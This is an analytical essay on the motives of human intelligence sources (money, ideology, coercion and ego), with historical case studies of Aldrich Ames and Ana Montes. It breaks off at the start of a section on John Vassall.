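# Why people become intelligence sources: money, ideology, coercion and ego

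## The MICE list and the work it describes

An intelligence source is a person who secretly supplies information to an intelligence service, usually about the government, army or company they work for. The officer who recruits, directs or looks after the source is the handler. The CIA calls the source an "agent" and the handler a "case officer". Some sources are volunteers, who offer to spy before anyone has approached them, and a volunteer who does so in person at an embassy is a walk-in. Others are recruits, whom a service, a friend or a relative approached first. The best-known explanation for why both kinds of people spy is MICE, an acronym for four motives: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego.

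The agreement needs explaining because it looks like a bad deal for the source. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the risks and burdens. A source risks execution or a long prison term. Sources who are exposed but escape prison will still almost certainly lose their jobs and reputations, and possibly their family and friends. Until then, they cannot openly enjoy what they earn from the work. The life isn't exciting either. A source has to keep performing well in the job that provides access (what a post or a set of contacts lets a person learn), while also meeting the handler's requests and travelling to and from meetings unnoticed. Some burn out, or make so many mistakes that the handler has to suspend contact for the safety of both. Handlers spend far more hours writing up the last meeting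 and preparing the next than they spend on the street.

The CIA teaches recruitment as a cycle of six steps. Officers first spot a person who might meet a need that analysts or policymakers have identified. They assess whether the person has the necessary access and begin to work out his or her motives and suitability. They then develop a relationship with the person and make the recruitment. Once the source is recruited, they provide training, set tasks and collect the reporting. Finally, they pass the source to another officer or end the contact. The cycle fits recruits better than volunteers, who have already decided to become sources when they make contact, so the service has to work out their motives afterwards.

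### The four letters

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) gives the fullest definitions of the four motives. David Charney is a psychiatrist who has interviewed imprisoned spies, and John Irvin is a former CIA officer. The examples below come from several writers.

- Money takes in greed and need alike, from plain avarice to a relative's medical bills or a child's education. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, had financial difficulties that contributed to his decision to spy for the Soviet Union, according to Payne and Mienie (2023), in *RASCLS vs. Ransomware*.
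- Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Kim Philby, an officer of the British service MI6 and a communist, spied for the Soviet Union without pay.
- Coercion or compromise works through fear of punishment or exposure. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, lured American and allied officials into sexually compromising situations.
- Ego covers a person's opinion of himself and the effort he puts into defending or raising it. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, and the retired CIA officer Jonna Mendez, in The World's *At the center of most spy scandals* (2016), put it down to his "immense pleasure" at deceiving his colleagues.

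The categories overlap, and several usually applied to any one source, according to the Engelsberg Ideas essay *The art of agent-running*. Charney and Irvin suggest that everything except coercion could come under ego, since people use both money and belief to express what they think of themselves. They add that ideology may be the real motive for a betrayal or only a rationalisation.

The motive assigned to a source can depend on who classifies him. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, worked jointly for the CIA and MI6 in the early 1960s. Burkett classes him as an ideological source, while Payne and Mienie class him as a man with a grievance, who felt that his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion. Both descriptions may well be true, but a table of motives allows only one "primary" entry per person, so whoever fills it in has to choose. Charney and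 Irvin warn of the same problem when they criticise verdicts such as "Ames was greedy", in which the analyst trims the account of someone's behaviour to fit the category.

### From "do not try to buy people" to money first

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime service that preceded the CIA, was created in June 1942. On 30 August its director, William Donovan, approved a training syllabus that included a list of suggestions for recruiting. Officers were to put quality first, learn a good deal about a candidate before approaching them, and suit the appeal to the person, for instance by arguing on religious grounds with a priest. The list ended, in capitals, with "Do not try to buy people".

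Another item on the list has held up better. Officers were to give the impression from the start that they belonged to a powerful and well-organised body, because "prestige counts heavily". The recruit had to believe in a patron, a person or institution that stood behind the requests, payments and promises.

The wartime setting partly explains the ban on buying. The syllabus belonged to the Special Operations branch, which trained its students in commando skills and leading resistance groups, and OSS officers mostly appealed to the patriotism of people under foreign occupation. A local activist who already hated the occupier needed an organisation more than a salary. Recruitment was also a small part of the training, taking up two of the fifty blocks of instruction in the OSS Advanced Training School by Burkett's count.

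During the Cold War, the CIA shifted its recruiting to officials of communist governments who had access to state secrets, and the injunction against buying people lost much of its force. Burkett writes that an average case officer today would explain why people spy with the four words of MICE, and that money would come to mind first. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who turned against the agency, similarly said of his work in Latin America that money was the lure in nearly every case. Time, which reported this, called his account "less than impartial". Agee was embittered, and he was describing only one region.

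American spy-catchers reached the same view by looking at the Americans they arrested. In October 1985, five months after Walker's arrest, the Washington Post (1985) compared his spy ring with Klaus Fuchs and the Rosenbergs, who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union out of conviction in the 1940s. The Walkers "were in it for the money", and the writer concluded that security officers could no longer focus only on people with particular political ideas. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official history of American counterintelligence, likewise describes a "new breed" of spies in the 1980s who wanted money and had no ideology. William Webster, as Director of Central Intelligence, told a reporter that he knew of no traitor since 1986 with any motive beyond money. Taylor and Snow, in *Cold War Spies*, quote that remark beside their own count of cases, in which money is also the most common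 primary motive. Webster held the post only from 1987 to 1991, so his remark covers a few years at most.

Agee was describing what a service offered to foreigners, while Webster and the *Post* were describing what Americans had asked for or accepted. The habit of naming money first blends these two observations. Neither shows whether the people who took money made better sources than those who did not.

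Charney and Irvin write that MICE "appears" to have been first set out in *On the Wrong Side*, the 1988 memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States in 1979. They think the idea was probably popular before that. It remains unsettled who coined the acronym. According to The Conversation's *How ordinary people are convinced to become spies*, Levchenko himself described MICE as an American mnemonic. ChinaFile credits the FBI with coining it "many years ago", and other writers call it a KGB term. Levchenko used "ego" to mean the desire for challenge, adventure and excitement, a narrower sense than most later writers give it.

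Most later variants of MICE were meant to fix the last category, ego. In 1992 the Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department body in California, kept money, ideology and coercion but divided ego into three: disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation (the wish to please another person), and thrills or self-importance. Payne and Mienie use "MICE+G", in which the G stands for grievance. Burkett tried to replace the whole list with six means of influence, under the acronym RASCLS.

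British researchers Stanier and Nunan made a longer list, presented in *FIREPLACES and informant motivation*, as a memory aid for police officers who handle informants in fast-moving work. The letters stand for financial, ideology, revenge, excitement, protection, lifestyle, access, coercion, ego and sentence. "Sentence" has no separate entry in MICE, and it reflects a difference between policing and intelligence work. American law enforcement agencies regularly offer informants a choice between jail and cooperation, Burkett notes, but CIA training actively discourages the practice.

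### Starting, continuing and producing

MICE explains, at best, why somebody becomes a source. Officers and writers also use it to explain why a source carries on, and sometimes to predict how good the reporting will be. But a motive that accounts for one of these may have little to do with the others.

The best evidence on how motives for starting and continuing differ comes from Project Slammer, an American government study that began with interviews of thirty imprisoned spies. Its first report, in April 1990, found that spies usually do not consider espionage until they already hold a position of trust. Once they had begun, the early excitement faded and the stress grew, but they were reluctant to stop because the risk of punishment was too high. The spying itself created that fear, so it cannot have been their reason for starting. Charney describes a similar course from his own prison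 interviews. He thinks the decision to spy grows out of "an intolerable sense of personal failure" and brings relief at first, followed by regret, loneliness, a feeling of being trapped, and dependence on the handler. Motive drift is this kind of change in what keeps a source working. For example, a person can begin for money and continue out of fear, or for the company of the handler, the only other person who knows the secret.

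Burkett has the same doubt about grievance and wounded pride. He writes that they may lead a person into espionage, but questions whether they will keep a source there "for decades". In the police literature, *The FIREPLACES Framework*, published for informant handlers by the British research centre CREST, also treats motivation as neither fixed nor singular. It advises handlers to assess motivation in existing informants as well as new ones.

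The quality of a source's reporting is even less closely tied to the original motive. A productive source's reporting is true, secret and useful to the service that receives it, which depends first on access. Even a fervent believer has nothing to give if he works in the wrong office. Officers in the CIA's recruitment cycle therefore check a candidate's access as well as his motives before they go any further.

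Practitioners believe that a source's motive slightly affects the quality of the information. Burkett thinks coerced sources are often angry and resentful, and do just enough to avoid the threatened punishment. Charney and Irvin call coercion the least reliable method of recruitment for much the same reason. Burkett also quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer after the Second World War, who had often seen American handlers cut off a source's funds to enforce discipline. Felix thought this reduced the source to "a mere pensioner" and could lead to highly unreliable information. These are the opinions of professionals who saw many cases but didn't measure the effect of motive, though their reasoning is sensible enough.

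Length of service does not indicate a source's value either. Burkett dates Penkovsky's spying from 1961 to 1963, yet his contribution during the Cuban missile crisis earned him the title "The Spy Who Saved the World".

### The kinds of evidence

Outsiders learn about sources from a few kinds of record, each with its own flaw. Declassified files, such as the OSS syllabus and the first Slammer report, are valuable because insiders wrote them for other insiders, but the service decides what to release. A handler's note on why a source cooperates also reflects on the handler's performance, so it may be self-serving.

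Court papers are a good source for dates, payments and documents but a weaker one for motive, because a prosecutor mainly has to prove what the defendant did, and a defendant awaiting sentence has good reason to prefer a sympathetic explanation.

Prison interviews go into more depth. The Slammer researchers gave their subjects hours of psychological testing and discussion, and also talked to people who had known them. Charney met Hanssen and two other convicted spies, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, as a member of their defence teams. He and Irvin believe that this made the prisoners less guarded. It may have, but it also meant that the prisoners were talking to someone on their own side of the case. In every such interview, the prisoner is also recalling his decision after arrest, often many years later. The Slammer report found that spies showed no remorse until after their capture, which suggests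 that a prisoner's account of his earlier state of mind may have changed a good deal over time.

Handlers and defectors can describe scenes and conversations in their memoirs that nobody else can. Memoirs are also products, and for many Soviet defectors a life story was the only thing they had brought with them that they could sell.

Counting cases is the only way to find out what is typical. PERSEREC built its database from press reports, trial records and unclassified official documents, and had 120 cases at the time of its 1992 report. That is a small number, and coding the motives runs into the Penkovsky problem. Such figures are also hard to use for predicting espionage, because hundreds of thousands of people with security clearances never spy, and many of them must also have debts, grudges and a high opinion of themselves.

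The most serious weakness in almost all of this material is that most known spies are known because they were caught. A source who retired quietly, and whose service has also kept quiet, appears in no trial record or prison interview. This could inflate the share of spies motivated by money, since paid spies give themselves away by spending, as Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, partly did. It could also inflate the share motivated by ideology. According to the *Washington Post* comparison of 1985, the ideological spies of the 1940s were the easy ones to find, because of their association with left-wing causes. Both effects are plausible, but nobody knows their size, so there is no simple way to correct the counts. Figures for length of service are also affected, because an arrest ends a career that might have gone on for years.

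## Aldrich Ames: spying for money

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He pleaded guilty, so there was no trial, but the plea required him to answer investigators' questions. Two official accounts followed within months: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) and the CIA Inspector General's report. Bank records and FBI surveillance support many of their dates and sums, but their accounts of his motives depend mostly on what Ames said after his arrest.

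### The debts and the offer

In September 1983 the CIA put Ames in charge of a branch that checked its Soviet operations for signs of betrayal, which gave him access to cases all over the world. He separated from his first wife the following month. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on $33,350 of credit-card and other debts, a total of $45,950, close to the $50,000 he would ask for. He also had a new car loan and was living with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat with expensive habits, whom he planned to marry.

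Ames told the Inspector General's staff that he thought the divorce would bankrupt him. In a jail interview with the Senate committee's chairman, he gave a milder account, saying he owed perhaps $10,000 to $13,000 on top of the settlement. He called it "not a truly desperate situation" and said he had clearly overreacted.

Many people overreact to debt without turning to espionage. Ames told the CIA Inspector General that several deterrents had weakened in his case. He said that his job allowed him to meet Soviet officials openly and that he did not expect a lie-detector test soon. Long conversations with those officials had also lowered his respect for the CIA's work, and he believed that rules for other people did not apply to him. Ursula Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), which shares its title with Charney and Irvin's article, lists a dysfunctional personality, a crisis and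 an easy opportunity as the three conditions for entering espionage, and Ames's debts account only for the crisis.

On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms-control specialist. The CIA believed Ames was assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source. Ames left an envelope for the senior KGB officer. In it he described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA, enclosed a page from an internal CIA directory with his own name highlighted, and asked for $50,000. On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy passed him a note agreeing to pay, and two days later Chuvakhin gave him the cash.

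Ames called this a one-time "scam". He said he believed the KGB already controlled the men he had named, so he was selling Moscow its own double agents. A 1994 New York Times account, which Wilder quotes, says instead that he sold the names of two KGB officers who were secretly working for the FBI. If that is right, he betrayed real sources from the start.

### The list

Ames said he considered himself finished once he had the money. Four weeks later, on 13 June, he carried five to seven pounds of CIA messages out of headquarters in plastic bags and gave them to Chuvakhin. The messages identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the CIA and the FBI.

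Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's chief of counterintelligence at the embassy, remembered it differently. Burkett quotes the scene from Cherkashin's memoir, *Spy Handler*. Cherkashin told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his security and that it would follow any rules he set. He then asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who could inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote a list of names on a notepad, tore off the page and handed it over. Cherkashin calls it a catalogue of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He says Ames asked only that these people not learn anything about him.

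The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, relying on interviews with Ames, states that he acted without prompting from the KGB or a promise of more money. Cherkashin was selling a book whose subtitle credits him with recruiting Ames, so he had a motive to claim that he did more than accept a parcel. Ames gained nothing obvious by saying that the idea was his own. But he also described himself in those weeks as almost "sleepwalking" and said he could not reconstruct his thinking, so his memory is not fully reliable either.

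Accounts largely agree that Ames made the disclosure to protect himself. A Soviet source who heard about him could report him to the CIA, so he gave up the people best placed to do so. He also told the committee's chairman that, deep down, he was convinced there was as much money as he could ever use. He therefore expected to be paid, but nobody had set a price for the most valuable information he ever delivered.

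The Soviet authorities executed ten CIA and FBI sources whom Ames had betrayed, and imprisoned others. The CIA Inspector General writes that the agency lost essentially all of its Soviet sources in 1985 and 1986. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA employee who went to the KGB at about the same time as Ames, caused some of this damage. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 lost sources. It concluded that Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, which left six losses that his betrayal could not explain.

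The arrests also put Ames in danger, despite what Cherkashin had promised him, because so many sources disappeared so quickly that the CIA had to suspect a leak. Ames told the New York Times that he was "anxious and amazed and shocked and scared". He said he would have passed on the names one by one, or not at all, if he had known what the KGB would do. His handlers later told him they regretted it, but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. The KGB then spent years laying false trails. In 1988, for example, one of its officers fed the CIA a story that blamed five of the losses on careless work by the sources or their handlers.

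### The payments and the arrest

After June 1985 Ames usually received between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at a meeting. Late that year the KGB told him it had set aside another $2 million for him. He had not asked for it, and he said the promise "sealed his cooperation". The payments continued after the CIA posted him to Rome in 1986. A KGB statement he received in 1989 showed about $1.8 million paid and $900,000 more held in Moscow. Burkett's estimate of $2.7 million for the whole case equals the sum of those two figures, so it may include money Ames never received. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence suggests that he may have received about $2.5 million.

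Ames spent much of the money openly. Between April 1985 and November 1993, his take-home pay was $336,164, but he spent at least $1,397,300. He bought a house in Arlington, Virginia, for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar. Colleagues noticed his capped teeth and Italian suits. He let them believe that Rosario, by then his wife, came from a rich family.

In November 1989 a colleague reported Ames, who had claimed that his money came from his wife Rosario's family. The colleague knew that her family was not wealthy. The inquiry moved very slowly. Its only investigator found three large cash transactions, left for a two-month training course, and then returned to other work. Ames passed a lie-detector test in April 1991. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, based on little information, that Rosario's family was well connected and financially stable, which seemed to support Ames's story.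 The CIA had seen a similar explanation prove true in 1988, when it looked into another employee who was spending far more than his or her salary and found that a spouse had inherited the money.

Investigators made the decisive connection in August 1992, when they matched deposits in Ames's accounts with the dates of his lunches with Chuvakhin. The FBI took over in 1993 and found a note in his rubbish about a secret meeting. It arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business. He and Rosario both pleaded guilty, and he received a life sentence while she received 63 months.

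Ames's spending gave him away, but he lived far beyond his salary for years before anyone acted on it, and the first report came from someone who happened to know his in-laws' finances. A paid source who spent more carefully, or whose wife really was rich, might be missing from the record of known spies.

### What the money meant

Ames spied for almost nine years and was productive. After a fuller damage assessment in 1995, the Los Angeles Times' *A Wounded Image Shadows the CIA* quoted the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee as saying that Ames had given Moscow a "veritable library" of classified estimates. But money did different things for Ames at different times, so his case isn't clear proof that money works.

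In April 1985, Ames wanted money to relieve his debts. He had in mind a figure that roughly matched them, and he says he meant to stop when he had it. If debt had been his only motive, he would have stopped in May. By June he was afraid, and by the end of the year he had been promised a fortune. In the 1990s he needed money again, this time to keep up the spending he had become used to. In June 1992 he wrote to his handlers that his most immediate need was money and that he had been forced to sell investments to meet current expenses. This is motive drift, even though "money" would describe his motive at almost every stage.

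He may also have valued the payments as proof that he was not a failure. That would fit David Charney's theory that the decision to spy grows out of a sense of personal failure, and some of Ames's career supports it. His first overseas posting, in Turkey, ended with a report that he was unsuited to field work. He received his last promotion in 1982. His work in Rome was poor, and a colleague recalled that he was very upset at being passed over in 1987 and drank even more heavily, while another service was paying him many times his salary.

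The timing doesn't fit so well. When he made his offer in 1985, he valued his post highly and his supervisor had rated his performance "excellent". The worst disappointments in Rome came later. The visible spending is also ambiguous, since people may buy Jaguars simply because they like the cars. Ames maintained that he had flaunted his money only once, when he replaced his first Jaguar with a second. The $2 million in Moscow would have gratified him whether he wanted a measure of his worth or wanted to be rich when he retired.

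It seems safest to use "money" only to describe what the KGB gave Ames. His reasons for wanting it changed over the years, and he could not always explain them himself. His view of the secrets may matter as much. He told the New York Times that he did not believe he was affecting the security of the United States, and someone who thinks his secrets are trivial does not need a very strong reason to sell them.

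### Paying for reports

A service that pays its sources also has to worry about whether their information is real. Paying by the report rewards fabricators better than honest sources, unless the service can tell them apart. A source who goes after real documents takes a risk each time and may find nothing for months, while one who makes things up at home always has something to deliver, at little cost and in much less danger. Services often can't tell the difference, because they are paying for information they have no other way of getting.

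After 1945, émigrés and freelance dealers in cities such as Vienna invented reports on the Soviet bloc, or put them together from newspapers and gossip, and sold them to Western services. American officers called these businesses "paper mills". The services badly wanted the information and had few sources of their own to check it against. A seller could also offer the same story to two customers, and each might then take the other's copy as confirmation.

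Salaried professionals can also be tempted to invent intelligence. In October 1991, a CIA officer abroad told the team looking for the traitor in the agency that a KGB officer had described a Soviet-born spy inside the CIA. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, investigators concluded that the CIA officer had probably made up the story to earn money or advance his career. He resigned, but the story had temporarily diverted the team from suspects including Ames.

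Ames's own deliveries were harder to fake. He handed over the CIA's actual messages rather than his description of them, and the KGB could investigate the people he named. The pressure on him grew after he returned from Rome, as his access shrank without any drop in his expenses. In 1992 he complained to his handlers that he would have to work harder to get material. A source in that position has an obvious reason to pad his reports, but Ames looked for more real material instead. In the autumn of 1993 he was copying CIA cables that had little to do with his job.

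Money creates a different problem when a handler uses it to enforce discipline. The source learns that his income depends on satisfying the handler, and the quickest way to do that may be to tell him what he wants to hear. Christopher Felix had this in mind when he wrote of the "mere pensioner" in *A Short Course in the Secret War* (1963). He thought cutting off the money could be fatal in a political operation. Burkett adds that the threat insults a source who has other reasons for helping, because it treats him as hired help. He concedes that money does give control over a source who is motivated only by money.

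A spy may also be exposed when his handlers stop paying him. John Walker, the Navy spy, blamed his arrest on the Soviets for cutting off his money, which he said left him unable to keep paying his former wife for her silence. She telephoned the FBI. Wilder, who quotes him, describes Walker as manipulative and callous, and he had every reason to blame someone else. But Wilder confirms that his former wife called after he stopped paying her.

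Regular pay avoids part of this. If the sum does not vary with each delivery, the source gains little by inventing something in a quiet month, and the handler need not haggle over every document. Banking money for later also gives the source a reason to stay careful and keeps some of the cash out of sight. Ames had both arrangements to some extent. Oleg Penkovsky died before he could use the money banked for him, but it went towards his family's care.

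Neither arrangement fully solves the problem. A fixed income can make a source lazy, so that he keeps collecting pay while producing little. Banked money did not stop Ames from buying a house with cash or writing urgent letters asking for more. Such money also has value only if the source trusts whoever holds it. In November 1993 the KGB's successor told Ames that it was holding $1.9 million for him, and three months later he was in jail.

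Russian officials kept paying at least one source after his arrest. While in prison, Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer arrested in 1996, sent his son to collect money from them. The son brought back more than $47,000, which Nicholson called a "pension", before being arrested by the FBI in 2008.

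## Ana Montes: spying from conviction

Ana Montes, an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), reported to Cuba for more than 16 years, and Cuba paid her no salary. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following March and received a 25-year sentence. The fullest official public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). The office's staff read more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings and interviewed her. Her plea agreement required truthful answers and lie-detector tests, so she had good reason to be accurate about what she had done. Her motives were harder to check, and most of the evidence for them comes from Montes herself.

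### An offer of translation work

Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in 1979 and soon held a top-secret clearance. She also studied for a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. There she came to believe it was cruel and unjust for the United States to support the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The American invasion of Grenada in 1983 hardened her view.

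Her anger doesn't explain much by itself, since most of the students and professors around her shared it and presumably very few became spies. Montes later told investigators, "I hadn't thought about actually doing anything until I was propositioned." The proposition came in the summer of 1984, when a fellow student who was already working for the Cubans asked if she would meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. At a dinner in New York that December, she met a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through Cuba. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Havana via Madrid and Prague.

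Translating newspaper articles was a small favour for the country she was angry about. Popkin's (2013) profile of Montes in the Washington Post Magazine quotes a secret CIA psychological study of her. The analysts thought that her handlers had manipulated her into believing Cuba desperately needed her help, and that this flattered her.

Her work at the Justice Department gave her access only to narrow and mostly historical secrets. She applied to the DIA in June 1985 and started there in September. In her debriefings she vehemently denied that the Cubans had directed her to the agency, but during the plea negotiations her lawyer had said that they told her to apply and helped with the application. She applied for other government jobs at about the same time, including one at the Naval Investigative Service, which rejected her. That looks like a general search for better access, though the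 Cubans could have suggested that too. Her denial calls for some caution because it mattered to her to be Cuba's partner, and she spoke of working "with" the Cubans, never "for" them.

### Memory, radio and restaurants

Montes decided early on never to take a classified document out of the building, where guards searched bags at random. She memorised reports at her desk, often over lunch, and typed them up on a laptop at home. She searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. Every two or three weeks, usually at the weekend, she ate with a handler at a restaurant in the Washington area and handed over encrypted disks. The Cubans sent instructions by shortwave radio as strings of numbers, which a program on her laptop turned into Spanish text.

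Her access grew as the DIA promoted her. She became its leading analyst on Cuba in 1993, and colleagues called her "the Queen of Cuba". She gave her handlers the real name of an American intelligence officer working undercover on the island. Michelle Van Cleave, who had been in charge of the official damage assessment, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised every American programme for eavesdropping on senior Cubans.

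In February 1996 Cuba shot down aircraft flown by the exile group Brothers to the Rescue, and the Pentagon put Montes on its crisis team. Peter Lapp, one of the FBI's two lead investigators in her case, told the Miami Herald that she met a Cuban officer every night of the crisis and that her information reached Havana within 24 hours. Lapp was promoting a book about her at the time, but few people outside Cuba knew the case better. If he is right, she was a very productive source as well as a long-serving one.

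### Company and approval

Spying left Montes with almost nobody to talk to. Her brother was an FBI special agent, and her sister Lucy translated wiretaps for the FBI, often in Cuban cases. Early on, Montes told an old friend about her trip to Cuba, then cut off all contact with her within days. At work she avoided parties and hurried back to her desk.

Her handlers "were emotionally supportive," she told investigators. "They understood my loneliness." When she fell out with the friend who had introduced her to the Cubans, in about 1988, they made a special effort to assure her that they still had complete confidence in her. They also awarded her a medal, which she could never take home. Around the age of 40 she became despondent about living alone, and they found her a lover. She enjoyed a couple of days with him but decided that she could not be happy with a "mail order" groom.

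In 1998 the FBI broke up the Wasp Network, a Cuban spy ring in Florida, and Montes's handlers stopped contacting her for months while they worked out what had gone wrong. She had panic attacks, crying spells and insomnia, and began taking antidepressants. "Something that gave me fulfillment disappeared," she said later. She still believed Cuba's cause was just, so she presumably missed the work and the people. She also had good reason to fear that the FBI would find her next, and that fear alone could explain some of her symptoms.

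Montes later fell in love with an American military intelligence officer and began thinking about starting a family. She wanted to stop spying, but her handlers refused. "I thought the Cubans would understand," she told her debriefers. Yet when she noticed people following her in the week before her arrest, she did not flee. In a 2004 interview with the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she said she could not have given up on the people she was helping. She may well have wanted to leave and also felt bound to stay. But she gave that explanation from prison, when the cause was one of the few things she had left.

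Other people explained her spying differently. The CIA's psychologists traced her hatred of powerful authorities to her father, who beat his children, but her sister Lucy had the same father and went to work for the FBI. Lucy told Ana in a letter that Ana had spied because it made her feel powerful: "You're no altruist." Charney and Irvin's suggestion that people use ideology to express what they think of themselves would fit both explanations, but it would be very hard to disprove, since almost any believer enjoys being on the right side.

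### Does conviction last longest?

Several other believers spied for even longer than Montes, and much longer than Aldrich Ames, who spied for nine years. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. Fidel Castro received them in 1995. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, lists the couple under "divided loyalties", a motive that has become more common since 1990. Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, received a 15-year sentence in 2024 after admitting that he had worked secretly for Cuba for decades. Kim Philby served Moscow for nearly thirty years.

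The comparison overstates the advantage of conviction, though, because money can also keep a source spying for a very long time. John Walker sold the US Navy's secrets for about 20 years, longer than Montes spied.

Unpaid sources are also harder to catch. Montes had no suspicious deposits of the kind that exposed Ames, and she lived frugally in a modest flat. The FBI knew that the spy it was looking for had bought a certain model of Toshiba laptop. The most useful financial record in the case was Montes's 1996 application for store credit to buy one, which Lapp found. One Defense Department counterintelligence official said that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". An unpaid source may therefore last longer than a paid one even if both are equally committed.

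The examples also come mostly from Cuban intelligence, which generally recruited people through ideology and rarely through money, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. American agencies rated the Cubans highly at managing sources, and Montes, the Myerses and Rocha all benefited from that skill. There is no matching group of well-paid Cuban sources to compare them with, so it is impossible to say how much of their long service came from belief rather than good handling.

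The better argument for conviction is that it does not end when the source gets what he wanted. Ames said he had meant to stop once he had his $50,000. In the 1970s and 1980s, the KGB recruited hundreds of Soviet Jews under duress to spy in Israel, in return for letting their families emigrate. Most of them gave up the task as soon as they arrived, according to the article *Soviet espionage in Israel 1973–1991*. They had cooperated only while the KGB could still hurt them. A believer has no such stopping point unless the cause wins or collapses. So conviction is probably one of the more lasting motives, but the known cases are not enough to show that it is the most lasting.

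### Terms set by the source

A source with this staying power is harder for a service to control. Montes told the Cubans that she would report only on countries she cared about, which at first meant mainly Nicaragua. She also refused to seek secrets beyond her own job. Ames, who needed to keep earning, could not be so choosy. Such refusals protect a source from suspicion, but the service may get nothing on a subject it badly wants to know about.

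Montes probably had less control than she thought. She maintained that the Cubans never gave her tasks, but Popkin writes that she received most of her orders by radio. She left nearly all security questions to her handlers. They also refused the request that mattered most to her, which was for permission to stop.

Her handlers had few of the usual ways to discipline her. They could not threaten to cut her pay, because she said she would have rejected any. They could give or withhold approval and company, and when the Cubans went silent for months in 1998, for their own safety, it showed how much these meant to her. They also had to keep her convinced that her work was helping people. That was easy while she admired Castro and saw Cuba as the victim of American aggression, but it meant they depended on a belief that outside events might change.

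### An idea or a state

Montes lost her first cause in 1990, when Nicaraguans voted out the Sandinistas and elected Violeta Chamorro president. The DIA assigned Montes to Nicaragua full-time that same year, an irony she later remarked on. She kept giving the Cubans information about Nicaragua while she looked for a way to move to the Cuba desk. She reasoned that the United States had already invaded Grenada and Panama and might now invade Cuba, which was losing its Soviet aid.

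Montes may have held a single belief all along, that small Latin American countries needed protection from the United States. But by 1990 she had also spent five years meeting Cuban officers, who praised her and kept her company, and they may have influenced her to take up Cuba as her new cause. Her own account is consistent with both explanations.

In a letter from prison, Montes wrote that she owed allegiance "to principles and not to any one country or government or person". That may be how she saw it, but the Cuban government received her disks and decided what to do with them. The Myerses were more openly attached to a state. Kendall Myers told the court that they had wanted "to help the Cuban people defend their revolution", and Herbig describes a secret allegiance to Castro as well as to the revolution. The FBI gathered evidence against the Myerses and Rocha by sending people who posed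 as Cuban intelligence officers. All three had to believe that these visitors came from Havana before they would welcome them, so principles alone were not enough.

Marcus Klingberg, who gave Moscow secrets from Israel's biological research institute, had a more personal tie to the Soviet Union. He was a communist, but he was also grateful to the Red Army for letting him fight the Nazis, according to Dawn's *Soviet spy who duped Israel dies at 97*. Such gratitude can survive considerable disappointment with the Soviet government.

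Belief in a state is more vulnerable to what that state does. After Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Prague Spring in 1968, many communists in the West left their parties. The invasion of Czechoslovakia also helped turn the KGB officer Oleg Gordievsky against his own side. A source with doubts may report less before stopping altogether. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs said in his confession that doubts about Soviet policy had made him unsure whether to hand over everything he knew.

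Ze'ev Avni, a devoted communist, spied for the Soviet Union from inside Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, until his arrest in 1956. Isser Harel, the Mossad chief who confronted him, recalled in JTA's *Story of Israeli spy for USSR revealed after court lifts ban* that Avni read newspapers and periodicals in prison and slowly lost his faith in communism. Avni then tried to repair some of the damage he had done. After his release, he became a psychologist and helped establish the Israeli army's mental health service, according to Ynetnews' *The Soviet spy who infiltrated Mossad and founded IDF's mental health program*.

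A prisoner has obvious reasons to announce a change of heart, and Harel had reasons to enjoy the story. Avni's later career makes it more believable, but doesn't show that he would have stopped spying if the Israelis hadn't arrested him. He would still have had handlers encouraging him and a secret that kept him from talking freely to anyone else. Montes, by contrast, was still unapologetic more than ten years after her arrest, and wrote to a relative that "some things in life are worth going to prison for".

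## John Vassall: spying under blackmail

John Vassall, a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow, supplied secrets to the KGB after its officers threatened him with photographs of him having sex with men. By his own account he first handed over papers in 1955. He continued at the Admiralty in London until police arrested him on 12 September 1962. He pleaded guilty, received an 18-year sentence and served ten years.

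Because of the plea, no court tested his story. A tribunal under Lord Radcliffe examined the case, and its report was published in April 1963. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that the government had first cut or altered a few passages for security reasons (Hansard, 1963). Vassall published an autobiography in 1975, and the National Archives released 13 MI5 files on him in 2022. Even so, the account of the threats comes mostly from Vassall. The National Archives' *Latest release of files from MI5* says only that he spied "likely under threat of blackmail".

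### The trap in Moscow

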